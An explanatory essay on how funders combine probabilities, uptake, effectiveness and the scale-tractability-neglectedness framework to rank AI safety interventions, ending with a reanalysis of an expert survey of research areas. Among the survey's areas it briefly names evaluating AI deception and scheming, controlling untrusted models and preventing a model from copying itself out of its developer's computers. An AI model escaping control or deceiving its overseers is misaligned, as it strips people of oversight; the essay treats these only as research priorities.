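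Unequal weights are a problem when the components are true probabilities and shares. Suppose a funder thinks success matters most and gives it a weight of 0.5 and the other components 0.25 each. This produces the same ranking as squaring every success probability and multiplying as usual. A's 0.2 chance counts as 0.04, while D's 0.9 counts as 0.81. The order becomes D, B, A, C, although nobody has learned anything new about the interventions. If the funder thinks 0.2 is too optimistic, it is better to use a lower number.

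The one good reason to use weights is to correct estimates of a component that vary much more between interventions than the true values do. A smaller exponent brings such estimates closer together. For example, taking the square root of the success probabilities shrinks the gap between D and C from 18-fold to about fourfold. A funder who does this should have some evidence that the estimates are too spread out.

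Other charity researchers argue that adding quantities with different units, such as years of healthy life and a percentage chance of success, makes little sense, and that a weight has no obvious meaning as an exchange rate between them. They prefer to multiply the quantities in their natural units and add up the separate effects.

One bad estimate distorts a product more than an average, which is the main objection to multiplying. If C's success probability is really 0.2 rather than 0.05, correcting it quadruples C's product but raises its average only from 0.37 to 0.42. However, the average is stable largely because it responds little to changes in any component. Stability alone doesn't make a score useful, since giving every intervention a score of 0.5 would be even more stable. When one uncertain number decides the ranking, it is usually better to try a range of values for it than to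 choose a formula that hides its influence.

If a reviewer rounds C's uptake of 0.1 down to 0, C's product and geometric mean both become 0, which eliminates C however good it is otherwise. Reviewers should therefore use 0 only when something is impossible, and 0.01 or 0.001 when it is very unlikely.

### When a weighted sum is right

Sums are appropriate when somebody wants several things for their own sake. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, two decision theorists, studied how to score such choices. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes trying the theory on a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to balance two problems, shortages and blood that expired before anybody used it. Keeney checked that her attitude to gambles on either problem didn't depend on the level of the other. If this holds in both directions, a formula with two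 constants describes the person's preferences:

*u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂*

Here u₁ and u₂ measure how well the person does on each goal, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The constant k₁ is the value of getting the best outcome on the first goal and the worst on the second, and k₂ is the reverse. The last term adjusts for doing well on both goals. If k₁ and k₂ add to 1, the last term disappears and the formula is a weighted sum. If they are both 0, only the last term remains and the formula is a plain product.

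The plain product is a limiting case, because Keeney's theorem requires both constants to be above zero. Keeney uses "multiplicative" for every case in which the constants don't add up to 1. The term can mislead people, because in most of those cases a zero on one goal doesn't make the total zero.

Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* describes a test for whether a sum is appropriate. A person compares two gambles, each decided by a coin toss. The first gives good outcomes on both goals or bad outcomes on both. The second gives a good outcome on one goal and a bad outcome on the other, and the toss decides which. If the person is indifferent between the gambles for all possible outcomes, a weighted sum is correct. Someone who prefers the first gamble treats the goals as complements, and someone who prefers the second treats them as substitutes.

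Uptake and effectiveness fail this test. The first gamble is an even chance of a perfect safeguard that everybody uses or a useless one that nobody uses. The second is an even chance of a perfect safeguard that nobody uses or a useless one that everybody uses. The first removes half the risk on average and the second removes none. Neither component has any value without the other, so k₁ and k₂ are both 0 and the components multiply. Success probability doesn't need the test, because calculating an expected value always means multiplying each outcome by its probability.

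A funder who values something besides reducing risk, such as open access to research for its own sake, might reasonably score it separately and add that score to the one for reducing risk. The score for reducing risk should still be the product of success probability, uptake and effectiveness. If the funder values open access only because it helps other safety researchers, then open access is another pathway to reducing risk, and the product for that pathway should be added to the products for the others.

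### Partial success

The basic formula treats success as all or nothing, whereas the coal panel allowed for several levels. Suppose A also has a 0.3 chance of producing a weaker method, with an uptake of 0.5 and an effectiveness of 0.08. Each level of success needs its own product:

*full success: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.048*

*partial success: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.012*

The total is 0.060, a quarter more than the original score.

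Averaging each component over the two levels and multiplying once gives too low a result, because the stronger method also gets more uptake and so covers a larger share of the risk than its share of the successes. The chance of some success is 0.5, the average uptake is 0.62 and the average effectiveness is 0.168, which multiply to 0.052.

### Benefits that need almost every developer

The basic formula also assumes that covering twice as much of the risk does twice as much good. This can fail when developers' risks are linked. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the entire industry, since a disaster might destroy public trust and force governments to restrict every developer. A reader could conclude that a safeguard is worthless until every developer has adopted it.

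Multiplying uptake by effectiveness gives a good estimate of the share of risk removed when each developer's risk is low, but overstates it when the individual risks are high. Suppose that each of ten developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If nine of them adopt a perfect safeguard, the chance falls to 1%, so covering 90% of the developers removes about 90% of the risk. But if each developer has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, at least one disaster is almost certain, and protecting nine of the ten lowers the total risk only to 50%.

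Some measures do have a threshold. An agreement to pause the training of more powerful models achieves little if one leading company keeps going. Suppose B likewise worked only if developers responsible for at least 90% of the risk used the standard. The two meanings of an uptake of 0.5 would then give different scores. B would score zero if developers responsible for half of the risk were certain to adopt it and the rest never would, but it would still score 0.036 if there were an even chance of everybody or nobody adopting it. The right method is to calculate the reduction in risk at each possible level of uptake and then take the average, weighted by the probability of each level.

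High thresholds are very hard to reach when developers decide independently. If ten equally risky developers each have a 0.8 chance of adopting A's method, the average uptake is 0.8, but all ten adopt it only 11% of the time. If A worked only when all ten adopted its method, its score would fall from 0.048 to about 0.006. A law that bound every developer and had a 0.8 chance of passing would give the same average uptake but keep the score at 0.048. This is a strong reason to prefer laws to voluntary adoption, but only where a threshold exists.

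Partial uptake might increase the risk. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that without regulation, cautious companies adopt safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. If A succeeds, it directly removes 24% of the baseline risk. Developers who don't use it initially account for 20% of the baseline risk, and the risk from them would have to rise to 44% of the baseline to cancel the gain.

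This seems unlikely for A, which adds at most 5% to the cost of training. The post also concedes that its premise about caution slowing companies down is perhaps its weakest, and that the top companies have similar capabilities even though they differ in safety. The argument is more worrying for an expensive safeguard that delays every release by months.

A rule's effect can also depend on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies, one that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue, and each can pay to make the system safer. In this model, a weak safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

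For example, suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns the general developer and the specialist 2 each, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units and the general developer makes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's final product to have at least 1.6 units. The general developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to add all 1.6. This raises the general developer's profit to 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 and still leaves the specialist a small profit, but the product's safety falls from 2 units to 1.6. Requiring the general developer to add 1 unit as well would restore the original level.

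This is a theoretical result, and real companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations. But it means multiplying the specialists' share of the risk by the rule's effect on them could give the wrong sign. The ranker also has to estimate how companies outside the rule would respond, and add any harm as a separate pathway.

### Choosing the rule

The ranker can answer these questions in order. More than one answer may apply to the same intervention.

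| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Does the benefit disappear if this link fails? | If so, multiply. If not, put what survives in a separate pathway. |
| Are there several pathways? | Add the products for the helpful ones and subtract those for the harmful ones. If two helpful pathways each remove a large share of the risk, use 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) instead of *a* + *b*. |
| Can the work partly succeed? | Calculate a product for each level of success, then add them. |
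| Does the benefit depend on nearly everybody adopting the result, or on who adopts it? | Estimate the reduction in risk for each plausible pattern of uptake, then average the reductions using the probabilities of the patterns. |
| Does the funder want something besides lower risk, for its own sake? | Try the two gambles. If the funder is indifferent, use a weighted sum of the goals, with the product as the score for reducing risk. Otherwise, include the interaction term. |

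## How cause prioritisation combines scale, tractability and neglectedness

Multiplying success probability, uptake and effectiveness gives a score for a single project, but it leaves out the project's cost and how much others already spend on the same problem. Funders who compare whole problems, such as AI risk and pandemics, often multiply scale, tractability and neglectedness instead, which accounts for both.

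### Three factors whose units cancel

The factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which has since become Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours adopted it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors like this:

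*scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved*

*tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources*

*neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar*

When we multiply the three, the share solved and the proportional increase both cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose that solving a problem would remove a 10% risk of extinction, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that doubling that spending would solve 1% of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase in resources, so it reduces the risk by 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 0.001 percentage points.

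### Adding points on a logarithmic scale

80,000 Hours converts each factor into points, with two more points for every tenfold increase. The points are logarithms, so adding them is the same as multiplying the factors. Part of its scoring table looks like this:

| Points | Scale: reduction in extinction risk if solved | Tractability: share solved by doubling resources | Neglectedness: current annual spending |
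|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | | $100,000 or less |
| 8 | 0.001% | 100% | $10 million |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 10% | $100 million |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 1% | $1 billion |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 0.01% | $100 billion |

The problem in the example gets 16 + 4 + 6 = 26 points. People can compare problems that don't involve extinction by using other measures of scale, such as years of healthy life, but 80,000 Hours calls the exchange rates between these measures extremely uncertain.

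Neglectedness scores for AI safety go out of date quickly. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety should be about six times as high in 2026 as in 2024. If spending across the whole field grew that fast, its neglectedness score would fall by about 1.5 points in those two years.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another when the gap is at least 4 points (a factor of 100), and treats a gap of 3 points (a factor of about 32) or less as a close call. Of the four hypothetical interventions, the highest-scoring, A (the new training method), removes only ten times as much risk as the lowest-scoring, C (the formal safety guarantee), which is a gap of 2 points. Under this very cautious rule, the whole ranking would be too close to call. The rule is probably too strict for four projects that share a baseline, because an error in the baseline affects all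 of them equally. But few rankings of AI safety projects have inputs good enough to make a twofold difference meaningful.

80,000 Hours scores some problems as 10,000 times as pressing as others, but it doesn't believe differences that large. A very high score may be a mistake, and work on a problem that seems unimportant can prove useful in ways nobody predicted. St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, adds that logarithmic scores and unnoticed correlations between the factors can both bias the total.

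### Why neglectedness is one divided by current resources

Let *R* be the resources already going to a problem, *u(R)* the good they do, and *U* the good done by solving the problem completely. The value of the next dollar is the slope of *u*, written *u′(R)*. The comments on Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) write the three factors in these terms:

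*scale = U*

*tractability = u′(R) × R ÷ U*

*neglectedness = 1 ÷ R*

The product is *u′(R)*, whatever the shape of *u*. But *R* appears in both tractability and neglectedness, so in general neither means much without the other.

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of resources does the same amount of good. Then *u(R)* = *k* log *R* plus a constant (using natural logarithms), and its slope is *k ÷ R*. Tractability becomes *k ÷ U*, which does not depend on *R*. Only neglectedness changes as the field grows, so ten times the spending makes the next dollar worth a tenth as much.

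Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this pattern in a field with many separate problems. Suppose their difficulty spans several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems costing $1 million to $10 million as $10 million to $100 million, and that harder problems are no more valuable on average. Solving the second group takes ten times as much money and does about the same amount of good, so each tenfold increase in total spending brings a similar benefit. The argument also works for a single problem of unknown difficulty, except that each tenfold increase then adds a similar chance of success.

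Some evidence supports the pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly level while spending grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would imply, though drug development may have slowed for other reasons too. He also cites a study that found logarithmic returns in mature scientific fields but square-root returns in new ones. The study measured progress by counting first-rate contributors, a rough proxy.

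The difference matters for a field as young as AI safety. With square-root returns, a sixfold increase in spending reduces the value of the next dollar to 41% of what it was, compared with 17% under logarithmic returns. Dividing by current resources would therefore make the field look far more crowded than it is if returns follow the square root.

In some cases the logarithmic rule fails completely:

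- Paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish costs about the same per tonne from start to finish. Kwa uses this example to show that neglectedness is irrelevant when returns are linear.
- Nobody had spent anything on a COVID vaccine when the disease appeared, but going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither amount could pay for supplying billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal.
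- If nobody works on a problem, *R* is zero and neglectedness is infinite. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.
- A problem may be neglected because nobody has found a way to attack it, or because no organisation exists that could spend the money. Neglect is then a sign of low tractability.

*Against neglectedness* (2017) also considers problems that yield almost all of their value when finished, such as developing a vaccine. It argues that diminishing returns hardly matter for these problems, since every part of the work is equally necessary. C is such a problem, because half a proof guarantees nothing. The argument is right if we know the total cost, but nobody knows what C's proof would cost. Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about a single problem of unknown difficulty therefore applies, and the chance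 that the next dollar completes the proof still falls as spending grows.

Tractability varies less than the other two factors if returns are logarithmic. Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and he thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. If a problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would almost certainly solve it, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore lie within a 100-fold range. Anyone who claims that a problem is 1,000 times less tractable than another needs a specific reason, such as that nobody has a plan for solving it.

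### Fitting the two products together

The framework was designed for comparing whole problems, but 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* also recommends it for comparing projects within one area. Someone ranking the four interventions could therefore use it, and should get the same answer as before.

We first have to decide what counts as the problem. For A, it could be getting the new training method invented and into use at every developer. Solving that problem would remove 30% of the 10% baseline risk, so effectiveness belongs to scale, which is 3 percentage points. Success probability and uptake determine how much of the problem the project solves, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so they belong to tractability. (If the problem were the entire 10% risk, effectiveness would move to tractability and the product would stay the same.)

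Neglectedness has no counterpart among the three components. Suppose that A costs $10 million and that other teams already have $40 million for the same problem, so A increases the resources by 25%:

*tractability: 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64*

*neglectedness: 0.25 ÷ $10 million = 0.025 per $1 million*

*product: 3 × 0.64 × 0.025 = 0.048 percentage points per $1 million*

Multiplying by the $10 million cost gives 0.48 percentage points, the same result as the basic formula. The other teams' $40 million appears in both tractability and neglectedness, so it cancels out. A ranker who has estimated A's success probability, uptake and effectiveness directly doesn't need to know that figure.

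The other teams' $40 million is still useful for checking A's success probability. If a project adds 25% to a field's funding and solves 16% of the problem, then under logarithmic returns, doubling the funding would solve about half of it. That is five times Kwa's baseline, so A's numbers look optimistic. If the other teams had $400 million, the same 16% would mean that doubling the funding could solve the problem more than four times over, which is implausible without a strong reason to think that A is much better than the average project in its field.

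### Counting neglectedness twice

Because neglectedness is missing from the three-component product, it is tempting to add it as a fourth factor. Suppose that A would have had a 0.4 chance of success in an untouched field, but other teams have already tried the easiest approaches, so the ranker puts it at 0.2. The ranker then multiplies A's score by another 0.5 because the field is crowded:

*untouched field: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.096*

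*crowding counted once: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.048*

*crowding counted twice: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.024*

Nobody else is working on B, the evaluation standard, so it keeps its full score of 0.036 and moves ahead of A. The ranker has treated crowding as if it quartered A's chances, when it only halved them. A ranker makes the same mistake by subtracting what other teams would achieve without the grant and then also applying a penalty for crowding.

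Adjusting for neglectedness is correct when the success probability describes the whole field. If 0.2 is the chance that at least one team succeeds, the ranker still has to work out how much of that chance comes from the extra $10 million.

*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025) ("BOTEC" stands for "back-of-the-envelope calculation") warns against another mistake, which is using a broad version of the problem to measure scale and a narrow one to measure current investment. If the world spends $1 billion a year on AI safety and $10 million of that goes to formal proofs, combining the scale of all AI risk with the $10 million makes C look 100 times as neglected as it should. This adds 4 points to C's score, which is enough to make 80,000 Hours reasonably confident in a wrong ranking.

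### Whether to estimate cost-effectiveness directly

Some critics think the framework adds an unnecessary step. A charity researcher argued in 2019 that only the good done per dollar matters, that anyone who knows all three factors already knows it, and that estimating it directly is often easier. He saw neglectedness as just one of many influences on tractability, along with political opposition and the need for coordination.

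One of his examples is a calculation by the economist Lant Pritchett. Paying all the world's economists for 50 years might cost $300 billion, and China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion in extra output. If the economists' only achievement was to make that change 4 percentage points more likely, they produced $560 billion in expected output, or $1.87 per dollar spent. A well-studied anti-poverty programme returned $1.72 per dollar. The calculation doesn't include how neglected economics is or how large the whole problem of slow growth is.

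In reply, a reader said he would struggle to guess what $1,000 achieves in technical AI safety. He found it easier to estimate how good a solution would be, how much doubling the field would achieve and how much the world already spends. Another reader answered that both methods require the same guess about how much money it would take to solve the problem. That seems right, although people may make the guess more carefully when they break it into parts.

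*Should you still use the ITN framework?* (2022) also favours direct estimates, and objects that people who use the framework rarely multiply the factors. It gives the example of an 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk that measured tractability per unit of effort but neglectedness in dollars, so the units didn't cancel. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that if we define the factors so that their product equals expected value, they are no longer the quick rules of thumb that made the framework attractive.

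A philosopher who examined the method in his doctoral thesis concluded that comparing problems mostly means comparing their best known solutions. Funders can sometimes reject a problem on one factor alone, because the problem is tiny, nothing would work, or others will solve it anyway. For the remaining problems, the only plausible basis for estimating tractability is some idea of what people could do with the money. He worries that funders will dismiss a problem after a quick look and never return to it, even though a longer search would have found a good solution.

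He also pointed out that the boundaries between problems are arbitrary. A donor could define helping one particular poor person as a separate problem. If nobody is helping that person, the problem is infinitely neglected, but helping them does no more good than helping any other poor person. The charity researcher replied that this is an extreme case, and that comparing the scale and neglectedness of, say, malaria and diabetes can still be informative.

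The critics are right about proposals that have a team, a plan and a budget, because success probability, uptake and effectiveness already give a direct estimate, which the ranker only has to divide by the cost. The framework is more useful to a funder deciding which fields to invite proposals from, when there is no specific project to assess. But a high score for a field is still weak evidence about any particular proposal in it.

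The framework's defenders have a different reason for keeping the factors separate, which is that limiting each factor's influence makes the ranking steadier. In the comments on *Should you still use the ITN framework?*, one reader notes that changing a single subjective probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ can turn a wonderful opportunity into a terrible one. This reader cites GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), in which Karnofsky contrasts reasoning through one chain of assumptions with weighing several perspectives. In cluster thinking, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

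The post's author replied by asking how to choose between an intervention that scores 10, 1 and 1 on the three factors and one that scores 1, 2 and 2. The products are 10 and 4, so the first wins. If every factor is capped at 3, the products are 3 and 4, and the second wins. A cap of 5 puts the first ahead again. Capping makes the ranking less sensitive to the estimates, but the ranking then depends more on the choice of cap. It also reduces a well-supported 10 as much as a wildly guessed one. Reducing only the scores that rest on poor evidence would be better.

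### Effectiveness as a series of multipliers

Products can also produce enormous differences between options. Kwa's *Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers* (2022) imagines Ana, a software engineer who earns $150,000 a year and spends a tenth of it on socks for her colleagues. He lists eight changes that would increase the good she does:

| Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Give the socks to local homeless people | 40 |
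| Give them to the world's poorest people instead | 10 |
| Give cash instead of socks | 2 |
| Give malaria nets instead of cash | 8 |
| Help farmed animals instead of people | 10 |
| Raise her salary to $600,000 | 4 |
| Donate 80% of it instead of 10% | 8 |
| Take big risks to found a charity or get very rich | 10 |

Together they multiply to 20,480,000. If Ana makes every change except the last, she does two million times as much good as she did with the socks, but only a tenth of what she could have done. She has to make all eight changes to achieve more than half of the maximum. Small shortfalls also accumulate. Somebody who gets 90% of the way on each of 50 independent choices achieves 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the possible benefit.

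Some of these multipliers depend on contested judgements, such as how to compare chickens with people, and Kwa says the total could be ten times too high or too low. A reader objected that real differences are much smaller because every action also has indirect effects, which add to the one pathway the multipliers cover. Kwa mostly agreed, and thought the indirect effects of giving socks to colleagues were probably at least a thousandth as large as the effects of founding a charity. If those indirect effects are also positive, the best option is at most about 1,000 times as good as the socks, rather than 20 million times. Another reader noted that if some multipliers are only 1.5, Ana could miss one of those and still achieve two-thirds of the maximum.

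An AI safety project can raise its score only so far by improving each component, since no component can exceed 1. Perfect effectiveness would multiply A's score by 3.3, perfect uptake by 1.25 and certain success by 5. All three together would increase it about 21-fold. A's team therefore has much more to gain from better research than from persuading the last few developers to adopt its work.

### Survival times flourishing

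In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) expresses the value of the future as the product of Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that destroys nearly all of the future's value. Flourishing is how good the future is if we avoid one, measured as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

His illustrative numbers are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, so the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Solving each problem completely would add:

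*perfect survival: (1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.02*

*perfect flourishing: 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72*

On these numbers, the second problem has 36 times the scale of the first. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a more technical supplement, calculates a ratio of 1.9 if Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%, and 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%.

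Forethought then applies the three-factor framework. It estimates that Flourishing has about 100 times the scale of Surviving and is 10 to 100 times as neglected, but is also 10 to 100 times less tractable. It concludes that the differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, and that Flourishing is at least comparable in priority to Surviving. But multiplying the estimates makes work on Flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable, a much stronger claim. The more modest conclusion presumably reflects doubts about the numbers, especially for tractability, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his view. Many decisions that affect Flourishing, such as who may use resources in space, need international agreement, whereas a single company or foundation can pay for research on keeping AI under control.

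The two factors may also be correlated. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing is 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run:

*0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95*

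Expected Flourishing in the worlds where a catastrophe would otherwise happen is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of the value calculated from the average. A's success probability likewise had to be the one for those worlds.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises a more detailed model in the series, which multiplies many factors between 0 and 1 to estimate the value of the future. That product can't be negative, but a future full of suffering would be worse than no future. With hundreds of factors, the average future could also be so close to worthless that Flourishing would matter astronomically more than Surviving, however intractable it was. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who wrote part of the series with MacAskill, replied that they left out negative futures to keep the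 argument focused, not because they consider such futures very unlikely or unimportant. If the expected value of surviving were negative, raising the chance of survival would do harm. Forethought avoids this problem by assuming that Flourishing is currently positive.

The basic formula for AI safety interventions measures only changes in Surviving. With a baseline risk of 10% and no other risks, A raises Surviving from 90% to 90.48%. If Flourishing is 10%, this adds 0.0048 × 0.1 = 0.00048 to the value of the future. Raising Flourishing by about 0.05 percentage points would add as much. If the new training method also made it slightly easier for a small group to seize power with obedient AI systems, A's entire benefit could be cancelled, and a score based only on the risk of catastrophe would not show the loss.

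## Scoring with rating scales instead of probabilities

All the formulas so far need probabilities, shares of risk or sums of money. Experts often find these hard to estimate, so many rankings multiply or add experts' ratings from 1 to 5 instead. That arithmetic is meaningful only for some kinds of scale.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how somebody can change the numbers without losing information:

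| Scale | Example | What the numbers show | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Which is greater | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | How big the differences are | Multiplying by a positive constant or adding a constant |
| Ratio | Length | How many times as great one thing is as another | Multiplying by a positive constant |

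Multiplying scores is meaningful only if they are on ratio scales, where zero means none of the quantity. Suppose we rank two rooms by temperature times floor area. A room of 10 square metres at 20°C scores 200, and a room of 19 square metres at 10°C scores 190. In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50, so the scores become 680 and 950 and the order reverses.

Success probability, uptake and effectiveness are all on ratio scales, because zero means no chance, no adopters or no reduction in risk. Ratings from 1 to 5 are usually only ordinal, meaning they show the order of the levels but not how far apart they are, so multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on computer security, illustrates the problem by relabelling the levels A to E, so that the product becomes something like B × C.

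Strictly speaking, we shouldn't even average ordinal ratings, because an average assumes that the steps between levels are equal. But Stevens didn't want to ban the practice, because it often leads to useful results. So we should check how much the arithmetic changes a real ranking.

### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy survey

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published *Expert Survey* in May 2025. It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 of them responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, by saying how strongly they agreed with two statements, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5):

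- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges "and implementing the resulting solutions" would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

The institute multiplied each area's mean importance rating by its mean tractability rating and called the result "promise". It left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, and ranked the other 76. The excluded areas include everything in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of how well AI can automate AI research. Their absence from the ranking doesn't mean that experts rated them poorly.

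These are the 15 areas with the highest promise, with some names simplified. The last two columns rescore the same answers in other ways.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Sum | Product if numbered 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 9.25 | 13.00 |
| 2. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 9.00 | 12.22 |
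| 3. Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 9.00 | 12.19 |
| 4. Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 8.89 | 11.81 |
| 5. Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 8.75 | 11.38 |
| 6. Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 8.63 | 10.97 |
| 7. Multi-agent evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 8.57 | 10.78 |
| 8. Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8.57 | 10.71 |
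| 9. Quantifying cyber threats | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.06 | 8.50 | 10.56 |
| 10. Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 8.50 | 10.50 |
| 11. Safety of multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 8.43 | 10.20 |
| 12. Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 8.50 | 10.00 |
| 13. Validating interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8.38 | 10.13 |
| 14. Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 8.34 | 10.06 |
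| 15. Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 8.25 | 9.75 |

Practical work on testing and monitoring scored well, while the mathematical theory of machine learning came near the bottom. The study of how training searches for good solutions came last, with a score of 4.67.

The institute says it listed only areas with a mean of at least 4 on both questions. Fifteen areas pass that test, including those ranked 16th and 19th but not the eleventh and twelfth on its list.

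### Adding or renumbering the ratings

Adding the two means keeps the same 15 areas at the top, except that the fifteenth ties with the sixteenth under either rule. The order hardly changes either. The main difference is that the twelfth area, with ratings of 5.00 and 3.50, moves up to joint ninth. The reason is a simple identity, in which the gap is the difference between the two means:

*importance × tractability = (sum² − gap²) ÷ 4*

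For the twelfth area, the sum is 8.5 and the gap is 1.5, so the product is (72.25 − 2.25) ÷ 4 = 17.5. Even this large gap lowers the product by only 0.56. Multiplying therefore penalises uneven ratings only slightly when all the ratings are fairly high.

The choice between adding and multiplying matters more for areas whose two ratings are further apart. The largest gap is 2.00, for access control and interface hardening (restricting who can reach a model and how), with ratings of 4.75 and 2.75. This area ranks joint 36th by sum and 44th by product.

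Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 would be just as reasonable as numbering them from 1 to 5. It can't change the order by sum, because every area loses two points, but it can change the order by product. For example, preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers ("self-exfiltration") has ratings of 4.00 and 2.75. Embedded agency, the theory of how a system should reason about a world that contains it, has 3.55 and 3.09. Using unrounded means, their products are:

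| Numbering | Preventing self-exfiltration | Embedded agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 11.00 | 10.96 |
| 0 to 4 | 5.25 | 5.32 |

The order reverses even though no expert changed an answer. This can happen only when each area leads on one question, because an area that leads on both stays ahead under either numbering.

A gap of 0.04 shouldn't matter to funders, but the starting number also matters at the bottom of the scale. Suppose every expert strongly agreed that an area was important and strongly disagreed that $10 million would achieve anything. On a scale starting from 1, the area would score 5 × 1 = 5, ahead of the last area on the list. If the scale started from 0, the area would score 0, which is probably too harsh, since "strongly disagree" doesn't mean that progress is impossible.

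The small number of responses is a bigger problem for the top of the ranking than the choice of formula. The first-place area received only three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If one of the three experts who rated its importance had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have scored 19.83 and come third.

### What promise leaves out

The importance question asks respondents to assume that somebody implements the solution, so uptake is in effect set to one. If we do the same for the four hypothetical interventions, their scores become:

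| Intervention | Success × effectiveness | With uptake |
|---|---|---|
| A: a new training method | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| B: an evaluation standard | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| C: a formal safety guarantee | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| D: an incident-reporting routine | 0.027 | 0.024 |

B moves ahead of A, and C's score rises tenfold, which moves it ahead of D. Formal verification of AI systems, the survey's closest counterpart to C, ranked only 54th even with this generous assumption.

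The two questions also leave out the chance that advances in an area lead to a solution. Importance is rated as if researchers had solved the area's core challenges, but tractability only requires measurable advances. Ten million dollars could produce several useful steps towards C's proof without producing the proof. Omitting this chance inflates the scores of the hardest areas most.

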